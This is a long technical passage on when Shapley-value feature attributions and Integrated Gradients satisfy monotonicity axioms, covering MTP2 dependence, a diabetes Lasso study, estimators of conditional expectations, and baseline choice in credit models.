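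Sundararajan and Najmi's data are not MTP2. For the records (1, 0) and (0, 1), the larger value of each feature gives (1, 1), which has probability 1/3, and the smaller value gives (0, 0), which has probability 0. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0, and the right side is 1/9.

The inequality holds for the same model, 100x + y, in the population where the two features agree 80% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. At x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises its attribution from −15.65 to 15.35. The direction is right, but the size is still a poor guide to the model, because the attribution rises by 31 while the model's output rises by 1. The other 30 points are credit for the information y gives about x, and demand monotonicity does not limit this exaggeration.

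### The direction of the model matters too

Reversing the coding of a feature can turn negative dependence into positive dependence. In the hiring pool, let z = 1 − x indicate the absence of a degree. Then z and y are MTP2, because the combination z = 1, y = 0 never occurs, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality zero. But the model becomes 100 − 100z + y, which decreases in z, so the theorem still does not apply. It requires a single coding under which the features are positively dependent and the model increases in each of them.

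With categorical features, this can be impossible. Suppose a model encodes three regions with two indicator columns, A and B, which are both 0 for region C. No record has both indicators at 1, so the data violate MTP2. If the regions are equally common and the model is A + 100B, moving an applicant from C to A raises the score from 0 to 1, but the attribution of the A column falls from 7.92 to −16.08. The applicant gets a large penalty for living in A because that rules out living in B. Swapping 0 and 1 in the B column would make the dependence positive, but the model would then decrease in that column.

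Owen and Prieur study the same pattern, which they call the simplest distribution with a hole. They illustrate it with a table of sea turtles that has one column for bearing eggs and another for being male. They show that a variance-based Shapley importance is still well defined despite the hole. Attributions for single predictions are also well defined, but they can move in the wrong direction.

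### Positive correlations are not enough

For two features, it is enough that the distribution of X₂ moves upwards or stays the same as X₁ rises. This condition, called stochastic monotonicity, is weaker than MTP2. It is also necessary for feature 1 to satisfy demand monotonicity for every model that is non-decreasing in both features. The necessity follows from models h(x₂) that ignore x₁. When x₁ rises from t to t′, feature 1's attribution changes by half the difference between E[h(X₂) | X₁ = t′] and E[h(X₂) | X₁ = t], so that difference cannot be negative for any non-decreasing h.

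With three features, the position of the remaining feature also matters. Fuchs and Wang (2026), in *An MTP2 property for conditional distributions*, rank several forms of positive dependence by strength and show that MTP2 densities imply stochastic monotonicity. They also give a distribution of three binary features in which stochastic monotonicity holds when conditioning on two features but fails when conditioning on only one of them. The probabilities that X₃ = 1 are as follows.

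| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| X₁ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Raising X₁ makes X₃ = 1 more likely at either value of X₂, but less likely when X₂ is unknown, because X₁ = 1 usually occurs with X₂ = 0. For the model f = x₃ and an input with x₂ = 0, raising x₁ changes x₁'s attribution by −0.18/3 + 0.2/6, or about −0.027. The Shapley value averages over every coalition, so a check that holds all the other features fixed can miss a violation. MTP2 rules out this reversal because it still holds after features are marginalized out.

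Positive correlations do not guarantee MTP2 either. *Lattice-Based Characterizations and Inference for Multivariate Dependence* (Pramanik, 2026) states that normally distributed features are MTP2 exactly when they have no negative partial correlations, which are the correlations between two features with all the others held fixed. Equivalently, the inverse of the covariance matrix has no positive off-diagonal entries.

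Suppose, for example, that x₂ is a student's overall mark, and that x₁ and x₃ are marks for coursework and an exam. Each component has a correlation of 0.7 with the overall mark, and the two components have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. All three correlations are positive. But among students with the same overall mark, those with better coursework tend to have done worse in the exam. If the model is f = x₃, the attribution of coursework changes by

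0.1/3 − 0.765/6 ≈ −0.094

for each standard deviation by which coursework rises. The first term comes from learning coursework before anything else, and the second from learning it after the overall mark. Someone who looked only at the correlation matrix would expect no trouble.

### Does positive dependence restore strong monotonicity?

Strong monotonicity can fail even when the features are MTP2, as it does in the √x example (independent features) and the loan example (positively correlated normal features).

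There is a restricted guarantee, however. Suppose that

- the features are MTP2,
- f₁ and the difference f₂ − f₁ never decrease in any feature, and
- x_i is the highest value that feature i can take.

Then 0 ≤ φ_i(f₁) ≤ φ_i(f₂), as strong monotonicity requires.

For the proof, take any model h that never decreases in any feature. The expectation E[h(X) | X_S = x_S] is an average of E[h(X) | X_S = x_S, X_i = t] over the possible values t of feature i. By Milgrom and Weber's theorem, none of these exceeds the expectation at t = x_i, because x_i is the highest value. Feature i therefore makes a non-negative marginal contribution to every coalition, and φ_i(h) ≥ 0. Applying this to f₁ and to f₂ − f₁ gives φ_i(f₁) ≥ 0 and φ_i(f₂ − f₁) ≥ 0, and by linearity

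φ_i(f₂) = φ_i(f₁) + φ_i(f₂ − f₁) ≥ φ_i(f₁).

If x_i is instead the lowest value, every inequality reverses, and the attribution becomes more negative or stays the same. This holds for any values of the other features.

Under these conditions, when x_i is at the top of its range, the marginal contributions of feature i are at least as large under the steeper model f₂ as under f₁, which is not true in general. SHAP's consistency theorem therefore also applies to this pair of models.

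Of the requirements, retraining is most likely to break the one on f₂ − f₁. The new model may depend more on feature i, but it may not depend less on any other feature. In the 80% population at the input (1, 1), x gets 0.5 under x + y and 0.85 under 2x + y. It gets only 0.42 under 1.2x, because it no longer gets credit for predicting y.

The position of x_i matters for the same reason as the one-sided condition for independent features. A value between two others can have negative marginal contributions for some coalitions and positive ones for others. The guarantee therefore excludes the loan example and all normally distributed features, since they have no highest or lowest value. A yes-or-no feature is always at one end of its range, so if all the features are yes-or-no and MTP2, the guarantee covers each of them at every input, provided that f₁ and f₂ − f₁ never decrease.

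### How often real data are positively dependent

Fallat and colleagues measured how restrictive MTP2 is for normal distributions by drawing 100,000 random correlation matrices of each size. MTP2 held for 5,004 of the matrices with three variables, 90 with four, and none with five, whereas a credit model commonly has dozens of features.

de Castro (2009) makes the point more generally in *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models*. He proves that affiliated densities are a negligible part of all continuous densities in a topological sense: an arbitrarily small change can make any affiliated density non-affiliated, whereas a density that is not affiliated stays so under all small enough changes. He also warns against Milgrom and Weber's informal description, that high values of one variable make high values of the others more likely, because it fits weaker conditions as well.

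Neither result shows how often attributions go wrong in real data, whose correlation matrices are not drawn at random from all possible ones. Fallat and colleagues argue that MTP2 becomes much less restrictive when the variables have a simple structure. A quarter of three-variable normal distributions are MTP2 if variables 1 and 2 are independent given variable 3, compared with about 5% without that condition. Models with a single hidden factor are MTP2 if every observed variable depends positively on the factor, as test scores might depend on ability. The data sets they discuss include the marks of 88 students in five mathematical subjects.

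A small breach of MTP2 also need not produce a violation in a given model. In the formula 1 + βd/2, slightly negative dependence matters only if the other coefficient is very large. De Castro's theorem covers whether the inequality holds exactly, not whether a particular model has enough slope in feature i to outweigh a small failure.

For data that are close to normally distributed, an auditor can check the signs of the partial correlations (45 for ten features). For other data, Pramanik proposes statistical tests that compare the observed frequencies of chosen sets of records. These tests check a finite number of the inequalities that positive dependence implies, so passing them does not establish positive dependence, though a rejection is evidence against it.

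No published theorem appears to link MTP2 to conditional Shapley attributions for single predictions. The guarantees above combine the Shapley formula with an auction-theory theorem that is over forty years old. The nearest published results concern importance over a whole population. Fuchs and Wang derive comparisons for the Sobol' index, which is the share of the output's variance that a set of features explains, not a Shapley value.

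Owen and Prieur come closer. They compute variance-based Shapley importance for a linear model with two features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and joint density

1 + θ(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂), with θ between −1 and 1.

This density is MTP2 when θ ≥ 0. Multiplying out their formula gives feature 1 an importance of

β₁²(2 − θ²/9)/24 + β₁β₂θ/36 + β₂²θ²/216.

With positive dependence and non-negative coefficients, this never falls as β₁ grows. When θ is negative and β₂ is positive, it falls at first, as it did for negatively correlated normal features.

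## The diabetes study: what has been observed on real data

The data and models in the examples so far were made up to produce a violation. Sundararajan and Najmi also computed conditional attributions on real data from 442 diabetes patients. The data include each patient's age, sex, body mass index (BMI), average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the task is to predict how far the disease has progressed a year later.

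The study used a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, trained on three-quarters of the patients. The model explained 35% of the variance and used only three features: BMI (coefficient 399), the fifth serum measurement, called s5 (291), and blood pressure (4.9). The data come from the software library scikit-learn, which scales each feature to a standard deviation of about 0.048. An increase of one standard deviation therefore raises predicted progression by about 19 points for BMI, about 14 for s5, and only 0.2 for blood pressure.

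Sundararajan and Najmi explained 20 inputs and estimated the conditional expectations in three ways. The first averaged over the rows that exactly matched the explained input. The other two smoothed the data by also including patients whose known features each differed from the input's by up to 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, respectively. The seven features that the model does not use received nonzero attributions.

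### "No significant failures"

The 2019 version of the paper reports no significant failures of demand monotonicity or strong monotonicity in the study. The 2020 version reports this only for demand monotonicity.

The 2019 statement is hard to reconcile with the credit for unused features. Strong monotonicity implies Dummy, so any credit for a feature the model ignores, such as age, violates strong monotonicity. With seven unused features and 20 inputs, there could be up to 140 violations.

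Sundararajan and Najmi may have meant only the features that the model uses. To test those, they would have needed a second model that is at least as steep everywhere in the feature being tested, and attributions from both models for the same patients. The study describes no such pair of models. The only other model it mentions is an ensemble of two small decision trees, which they used to look for failures of linearity.

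Even the narrower statement about demand monotonicity depends on which way the output is coded. If changing only an unused feature, such as age, changes its attribution, demand monotonicity fails for either the model or its negative. It could hold for a score that measures disease progression but fail for the same score reversed to measure health.

### When every value is unique

Exact matching also has a problem that has nothing to do with correlation. Suppose that no other patient shares any of the explained patient's values. Knowing any one feature then identifies the patient, so v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, whose worth is the average prediction. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference from the average, and the rest get nothing. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so

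φ_i(f) = [f(x) − average prediction] / n

for every feature, whatever the model does with it.

In the diabetes data, many patients share an age or a sex, so the attributions differ between features. Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise, which hardly changed any patient's record but made every value unique. All ten features then received identical attributions.

Strong monotonicity then no longer has anything to do with feature i. The attribution shrinks whenever the whole prediction moves closer to the average. Suppose a patient has a BMI half a standard deviation below average, an s5 two standard deviations above average, and average blood pressure. The Lasso model's prediction is about 18.2 points above average, so each of the ten features gets an attribution of 1.82. This includes age, which the model ignores, and BMI, which lowers this patient's prediction. If we raise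 the BMI coefficient by 50%, the prediction drops to 13.4 points above average, and the attribution of every feature falls to 1.34, including that of BMI, even though the model now depends more on BMI.

For a linear model, a small increase in a feature's coefficient causes a violation exactly when a patient's feature value and prediction are on opposite sides of their averages. If the feature and the prediction are jointly normal with correlation r, this happens for a fraction arccos(r)/π of patients. The fraction is about 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and half for a correlation of 0.

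Demand monotonicity has the opposite difficulty, because exact matching leaves almost nothing to test. The test needs two patients who differ in only one feature and share the other nine values. If all values are unique, the data contain no such pair. Inventing a patient does not help either, because for many coalitions no patient in the data would match the invented one.

Smoothing reduces the problem only for small coalitions. If a feature is normally distributed, about 16% of patients are within 0.2 standard deviations of its average. Of the roughly 331 training patients, about 52 would match an average patient on one feature. If the features were independent, about 8 would match on two and one on three. There would be more matches if the features were correlated, and fewer for unusual patients. With ten features, a feature comes fourth or later in 70% of orders, when at least three others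 are already known and there may be nobody left to average over except the patient. Wider windows keep more patients, but they also mix in people who differ on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the amount of smoothing changed the attributions, such as those of the second serum measurement, and that it was unclear how much to use.

### Estimating the conditional expectation

Matching is one of many ways to estimate a conditional expectation. In their 2023 comparison, Olsen and colleagues divided the methods into two families. Monte Carlo methods estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, draw samples from it and average the model's output. Regression methods train a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone, because the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional expectation.

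Training a separate regression for every coalition was often accurate but slow, since ten features have 1,024 coalitions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN reads a table of examples and makes predictions for new rows without further training.

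True attributions are unknown for real data, so both studies score a method by the average squared difference between the full prediction f(x) and the estimated worth of each coalition. This score equals the method's squared error plus a constant that is the same for every method. Scores can therefore be compared between methods, but a score does not show how close a method is to the truth. The table gives scores for the diabetes data, using a model built on linear combinations of the features, and for red wine data, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

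| Estimator | Diabetes | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Assume a normal distribution | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Linear regression per coalition | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| Random forest per coalition | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN per coalition | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 |

TabPFN scored best on the diabetes data, but barely better than linear regression, which took two seconds. Assuming independence scored poorly, which shows that correlation matters in these data, where the absolute correlation between features averages 0.35 and reaches 0.90. On the wine data, TabPFN was at best slightly ahead of assuming independence and far behind the random forest. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based methods when the model is not smooth, which understates the gap on wine. This weakness matters for auditing credit models, many of which are built from trees.

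A good score does not guarantee that a method detects violations correctly. Olsen and colleagues point out that the score measures errors in the worths of coalitions, which may cancel in the Shapley formula. But they may not cancel, and very small differences can determine whether an attribution grows or shrinks.

The earlier loan applicant, with income 0.5 and savings 1.5 standard deviations above average, shows how estimation error can hide a violation or make one appear where there is none. Raising the coefficient of income lowers its attribution if the correlation is above 2/3 and raises it if the correlation is below 2/3. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, so that doubling the coefficient from 1 to 2 lowers the attribution from 0.150 to 0.125. In about one in eight samples of 331 people, the estimated correlation would be below 2/3, which would hide the violation. If the true correlation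 were slightly below 2/3, an error in the other direction would make a false violation appear. Assuming independence hides every violation of this kind, because it sets the correlation to zero.

Comparing two models introduces another error if the auditor fits new regressions for each. A random forest trained on the outputs of f₁ may divide the patients differently from one trained on the outputs of f₂, and this difference alone can lower an attribution. Monte Carlo samples avoid this problem because they do not depend on the model, and Olsen and colleagues recommend reusing them to save time when explaining several models. Reusing them also compares both models under the same estimated distribution, so any violation is real for that distribution, though perhaps not for the true one.

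### Models constrained to be monotone

Strong monotonicity applies only to models whose output never decreases when the feature alone increases, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Many tools for training boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, can enforce this property as a constraint.

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to predict recurrence of bladder cancer in 435 patients. They constrained seven of the 18 features, including tumour stage and age, so that a worse value could never lower the predicted risk, then refitted the model without the constraints. When they worsened one feature at a time, the unconstrained model's predicted risk fell in 47.5% of cases and the constrained model's never did. The constraints did not reduce accuracy.

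They also report rates of "SHAP violations", which in the constrained model range from 0% for carcinoma in situ (an early, flat form of cancer) to 10.8% for age. These rates do not establish that demand monotonicity fails in a monotone model, because they do not define a SHAP violation in the main text or say which value function the attributions use. If the count compares patients who also differ in other features, interactions in the model could produce violations under any value function.

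The two fits do not test strong monotonicity either. The unconstrained model has negative slopes in places, and nothing ensures that either model is steeper than the other everywhere. The constraints in fact nearly removed tumour stage from the model, leaving it 17th of 18 features in importance.

Several finance studies have examined attributions for monotone models, but they used fixed baselines instead of conditional expectations. Chen compared a monotone credit model with an unconstrained neural network. For one applicant, adding a late payment lowered the network's predicted probability of default by 0.015 but raised the baseline Shapley attribution of late payments, so an attribution can move in the right direction even when the model's prediction does not.

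*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) proves monotonicity properties of baseline Shapley for text and illustrates them with a language model that scores the sentiment of financial statements. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses baseline Shapley values, averaged over applicants who passed, to derive reasons for refusing credit. These results do not carry over to conditional attributions.

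### How to measure the rate of violations

A proper test needs pairs of models whose slopes are ordered everywhere. Two models trained separately will rarely meet this condition, but boosted trees make such pairs easy to build. The first model, f₁, is trained on last year's data with the constraint that it never decreases in feature i. The second, f₂, keeps all of f₁'s trees and adds new ones trained on this year's data under the same constraint. The difference f₂ − f₁ is the sum of the new trees, which never decreases in feature i, so any rise in feature i raises f₂ by at least as much as f₁. This is the equivalent condition for trees, which have steps instead of slopes. The new trees may use the other features freely, as in ordinary retraining.

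The comparison should use the model's raw score, the sum of the trees, because converting the score to a probability can reverse the order of the slopes. The same change in score moves a probability of 99% much less than one of 50%. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on several credit data sets, which would be suitable material.

The auditor would then estimate the conditional distribution once, draw one set of samples for both models, and count the held-out people for whom the magnitude of feature i's attribution falls. The size of each fall matters as well as the count, since a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 is unlikely to mislead anyone. Three further checks would help to interpret the result:

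- Re-estimating the distribution on resampled data shows which violations persist and which come and go with the sample.
- Random-baseline attributions for the same pairs show how many violations occur without conditioning. Those come from background values on both sides of the explained value.
- Artificial data drawn from a known distribution make it possible to compute the true attributions, and so to count false alarms and missed violations. Olsen and colleagues measured the accuracy of their estimators in this way.

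The diabetes data would be an easy place to start. Olsen and colleagues found that most of the features look roughly normal, apart from the fourth serum measurement, and the Lasso model is linear. One could therefore use the sign condition for linear models of normal features to identify, for each of the 442 patients, the features whose attribution would shrink if their coefficient rose slightly. This requires only the covariance matrix and the coefficients, not a second model.

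## Replacing the conditional expectation with a fixed baseline

The violations in the earlier examples all arise because the value function averages the model's output over data. Baseline Shapley instead sets every absent feature to its value in one reference input x′. With this value function, model-level strong monotonicity holds for every pair of models, every explained input and every baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi state this result but omit the proof, which is short.

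### The proof

As shown earlier, the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the integral of the model's slope as the feature moves from x′_i to x_i. We can write it as

(x_i − x′_i) · m_S(f),

where m_S(f) is the average of ∂f/∂x_i between x′_i and x_i, with the features in S at their explained values and the rest at their baseline values. The Shapley formula then gives

bs_i(x, x′, f) = (x_i − x′_i) · Σ over S of weight(S) · m_S(f).

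Suppose ∂f₂/∂x_i ≥ ∂f₁/∂x_i ≥ 0 everywhere. Then m_S(f₂) ≥ m_S(f₁) ≥ 0 for every S, and the weighted sums are in the same order. The factor x_i − x′_i is the same for both models, so the two attributions never have opposite signs, and the one for f₂ is at least as large in magnitude.

The proof uses slopes only inside the box with opposite corners x′ and x, so how the two models compare outside it does not matter. In four earlier examples, the attribution of the feature with the increased slope changes as follows.

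| Change of model | Baseline | Conditional | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: coefficient of income from 1 to 2 | average applicant | 0.1 → 0 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Hiring: coefficient of experience from 0.2 to 0.6 | average candidate | −0.6 → −0.2 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| √x + y to x + y, at (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.032 → 0 | 0.414 → 1 |
| y to 0.1x, at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.15 → 0.035 | 0 → 0.1 |

A fixed baseline also makes a feature's marginal contribution the difference between two outputs of the model itself, with the other features held fixed. If the feature is above its baseline value, a model that is steeper in that feature produces larger marginal contributions, so by SHAP's consistency theorem the feature's attribution is no smaller.

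The argument does not require slopes, so it also applies to models of text, which have none. Chen and Guo compare the effect on two models, f and g, of switching a feature from its baseline value to its explained value. If the switch adds at least as much to f as to g, whatever values the other features take, then the feature's baseline Shapley attribution is at least as large for f as for g.

They illustrate this with a language model that assigns companies to industries, treating each industry's probability as a separate model. The text describes a lender as "a leading AI lending marketplace", and the baseline leaves out "AI" and "lending". Adding "AI" raises the probability of technology by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it. It lowers the probability of finance by 0.13 without "lending" and by 0.49 with it. The attribution of "AI" for each industry is the average of the two changes,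 about 0.55 for technology and −0.31 for finance.

### Uniqueness by way of cost-sharing

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, under some technical conditions, baseline Shapley is the only method comparing an input with one baseline that satisfies linearity, Dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry. The theorem also requires efficiency, since a rule that always gives every feature zero has all the other properties. They describe efficiency as part of the framing of the problem.

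The theorem builds on a 1999 cost-sharing result by Friedman and Moulin. In their setting, x_i is the amount person i demands and f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. They showed that the Shapley–Shubik method, which is baseline Shapley with a baseline of zero, is the only way to share the cost that satisfies these axioms and efficiency.

Friedman and Moulin's theorem does not apply to models directly because, unlike a cost, a model can decrease in a feature, and a feature can be below its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi handle these cases in two steps. First, they shift each feature so that its baseline value is zero, and reverse the sign of any feature whose explained value would then be negative. By affine scale invariance, this changes no attribution. Second, they write the model as the difference of two models that never decrease. By linearity, the attributions are then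 the difference between two sets of cost shares, and the theorem determines each set.

For example, let f = x₁x₂ − x₁, with both features between 0 and 1. Its slope in x₁ can be as low as −1. Adding x₁ + x₂ to f gives x₁x₂ + x₂, and neither of these two functions decreases when a feature increases. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 0.5 and 1.5 for x₁x₂ + x₂, and 1 and 1 for x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives −0.5 and 0.5, the baseline Shapley attributions for f.

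The 2020 version of the paper states that linearity and affine scale invariance are enough for this reduction. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, refute this with a one-feature model and the rule f(x′) − f(x), which is linear and scale-invariant but has the wrong sign. It gives negative shares when the cost rises, so it is not a cost-sharing method in Friedman and Moulin's sense.

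They repair this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the model's output never decreases as the features move from their baseline values towards their explained values. The 2019 version of Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem already included a similar condition. The wrong-signed rule refutes the reduction as stated, but it also violates demand monotonicity, so it is not a counterexample to the uniqueness of baseline Shapley.

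The theorem's axioms do not include strong monotonicity. If strong monotonicity replaced demand monotonicity, the theorem would fail, because another well-known method has all the remaining properties.

### Integrated Gradients

That method is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for neural networks in 2017. It moves all the features from the baseline to the explained input at once, along a straight line, and credits each feature with the effect of its own movement:

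IG_i(x, x′, f) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the model's average slope in feature i along the line. A model that is steeper everywhere has a larger average slope, so the proof for baseline Shapley works here too.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can still disagree. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (5, 1). The output is 125 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone, and 216 with both. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ the average of 125 and 215, which is 170, and gives x₂ the average of 1 and 91, which is 46. Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features' values, which seems natural for a model that uses only their sum.

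However, Integrated Gradients can violate demand monotonicity. Chen repeats an example from Friedman and Moulin, f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) with baseline (0, 0). If x₂ = 1 and x₁ rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the Integrated Gradients attribution of x₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, and raising x₁ tilts this line towards a region where f rises more slowly with x₁. Baseline Shapley changes one feature at a time, so raising x₁ only extends the segments along which x₁ changes, and the attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

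For smooth models and a fixed baseline, every method that averages over paths on which each feature moves only towards its explained value is also strongly monotone. A feature's movement along such a path never changes sign, so a steeper slope can only increase its credit. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, in this setting, these are exactly the methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, Dummy and non-decreasing positivity.

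Strong monotonicity can fail if a feature turns back along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) that passes through (0, 1) and (1, 1), so x₂ rises to 1 and then returns to 0. For the model x₁x₂, the attribution to x₂ is −1, because x₁ is 0 while x₂ rises and only the return has an effect. The model x₂ is at least as steep in x₂ everywhere on the unit square, but the effects of the rise and the return cancel, so x₂ gets 0.

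### Attribution per unit of change

Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom compares magnitudes and requires non-negative slopes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, drop both restrictions by dividing each attribution by the distance that the feature has moved. Their monotonicity axiom says that if ∂f₁/∂x_i ≤ ∂f₂/∂x_i throughout the box between baseline and input, then

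A_i(f₁)/(x_i − x′_i) ≤ A_i(f₂)/(x_i − x′_i),

where A_i is the attribution. A feature that has not moved must get zero.

For the earlier applicant with a below-average income, raising the coefficient from 1 to 3 lowers the attribution but raises the attribution per unit from 1 to 3. Likewise, if a negative slope rises from −5 to −1, so does the attribution per unit. Baseline Shapley satisfies this version because its attribution per unit is a weighted average of the slopes m_S(f).

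Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then extend the axiom to compare different features. If one model is at least as steep in feature j as another is in feature i, then j must get at least as much credit per unit as i. They prove that, for analytic models, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this symmetric monotonicity together with efficiency, linearity and Dummy. Baseline Shapley must therefore violate symmetric monotonicity.

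Chen gives an example that uses a single model, log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ might count payments more than two months late and x₂ payments one to two months late. Longer delays always matter more, but each further late payment adds less than the one before. For a borrower with four long delays and one short one, and a baseline of zeros, the two methods assign credit as follows.

| Method | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 1 | x₁ per payment | x₂ per payment |
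|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

In half the orders, baseline Shapley adds the short delay to a clean record, where any late payment has a large effect. It always adds the four long delays at once, so their average effect includes the later ones, which matter little. A borrower could conclude from these numbers that short delays are worse than long ones.

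Chen found the same reversal on real credit data, in a neural network constrained to treat longer delays as more serious. It occurred for a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one payment 60 to 89 days late. Integrated Gradients can show such a reversal only if the model somewhere treats the shorter delay as more serious, but baseline Shapley can show one even if the model never does.

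Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, states that in general the Shapley value satisfies symmetric monotonicity only when both sides of the comparison concern the same feature, where the condition is Young's. Chen also assumes that the explained input is above the baseline in every feature, supposedly without loss of generality. The assumption does lose generality for signed comparisons, because the inequality reverses below the baseline, as in the income example. Dividing by the distance avoids the reversal.

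Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, derive axioms from finance and likewise find that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients each satisfy most but not all of them. Strong monotonicity compares the same feature in two models, and either method is suitable for that comparison. Integrated Gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient evaluations, whereas an exact baseline Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every coalition. But Integrated Gradients does not work for boosted trees, because their gradients are zero except at the steps.

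### What a baseline costs

Someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice can reverse an attribution's sign. For the function √x + y, the value x = 2 gets positive credit against a baseline of x = 1 and negative credit against a baseline of x = 3. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention that this is a problem for images, where the usual baseline is entirely black. A classifier may recognise a blackbird by its black pixels, but those pixels get no credit.

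Sundararajan and Najmi present this as useful flexibility. To tell rejected applicants what they could change, a lender can choose a baseline that matches the applicant in features such as age, so that only changeable features get credit. Choosing the baseline can also hide discrimination. If the moving company from earlier, which hires every man and no woman, explains why it hired a man, sex gets all the credit with a female baseline but none with a male one.

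The baseline must also stay the same when the model changes. Suppose a lender raises the coefficient of income from 1 to 1.5 and, because applicants have become richer, moves the baseline income from 0 to 1. For an applicant with an income of 2, the attribution of income then falls from 2 to 1.5. Strong monotonicity does not cover this comparison, but a lender that updates its "average applicant" every year will routinely produce such cases.

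Defenders of conditional expectations emphasise the other drawback, that many mixtures of the explained input and the baseline may be impossible. In the first loan score example, where every applicant had both a job and savings or neither, a lender could replace the model 4x₁ with 4x₂. With a baseline of zeros, this would move all 4 points of credit from the job to savings without changing any decisions.

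Integrated Gradients can also evaluate the model on impossible inputs, such as 1.5 late payments, because it follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. For images, its intermediate inputs look less strange than those of baseline Shapley. With a black baseline, they are dimmer copies of the original, while baseline Shapley mixes black and original pixels, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out.

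This objection also applies to the axiom. Strong monotonicity compares slopes at every point of the domain, including points where no data could occur. If the model's behaviour at those points is meaningless, then part of the comparison between a "steeper" and a "milder" model is meaningless too. Anyone who accepts the axiom as a requirement therefore already accepts that the model's behaviour at those points matters.

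Sundararajan and Najmi show that baseline Shapley is a limiting case of conditional attribution for an artificial population. In this population, each feature independently takes its explained value with a small probability ε and its baseline value otherwise. Given the features in S, the others almost certainly take their baseline values, so E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] approaches f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}) as ε goes to 0. The features are independent and have at most two values each. As shown earlier, finite data must have both properties for strong monotonicity to hold without exception. Using a fixed baseline therefore replaces the real population with this artificial one.

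### Why averaging over baselines brings the violation back

If a user cannot settle on one baseline and averages over many, the factor x_i − x′_i is positive for baselines below the explained value and negative for those above it. Their contributions can then cancel, as they did in the √x example.

Averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines has the same effect. In the √x example, both methods give identical numbers because they assign each feature of an additive model its own change in output. Dividing by distance doesn't help either, since there is no longer a single distance. One could instead average the attributions per unit, and this average would rise with the slope, but it would measure the model's typical slope and not divide up the prediction.

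A related problem appears when Chen (2025) uses baselines to attribute risk. The worth of a coalition of assets is the risk of the portfolio when the assets outside the coalition have a constant return. Absent assets are fixed, but the risk of those present still depends on their correlations. For the portfolio cX₁ + X₂, with standardised returns that have a correlation of −0.8, the variance attributed to the first asset is

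c² − 0.8c.

If c rises from 0.4 to 0.6, this goes from −0.16 to −0.12, so its magnitude falls. With risk measured by the standard deviation, Chen's formula for two assets gives an attribution that is zero at c = 0 and never falls as c rises. Its rate of increase is (1 + r)/2, which cannot be negative because r, the correlation between the first asset and the portfolio, is at least −1.

### Backgrounds on one side

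If all background points lie on the same side of the explained input in each feature, nothing can cancel when the attributions are averaged over these baselines, so the average remains strongly monotone. The side may differ between features. The averaged attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average output over the background.

Lundstrom and colleagues arrive at a similar restriction when they extend non-decreasing positivity to distributions of baselines. Their version guarantees non-negative attributions only if the model's output never decreases on the way from any baseline to the explained input. For a model that strictly increases in every feature, this means no baseline exceeds the input in any feature.

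The simplest one-sided background is an extreme one. Chen's credit study uses a baseline of zeros, and since none of its features can be negative, no borrower is below the baseline on any feature. Such a baseline can be an odd combination of values, though. In the credit data, it combines a perfect payment history with no income. A set of reference records would be one-sided for all borrowers only if every record were at least as extreme as every borrower, so the records could vary little.

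Alternatively, one can select a background for each person from the real data by keeping only the records on the chosen side in every feature, but there are rarely enough of them. The diabetes data have nine features with more than two values. If these were independent and a patient were at the median of each, only one record in 512 would be on the chosen side in all nine, which is fewer than one record on average among 442 patients.

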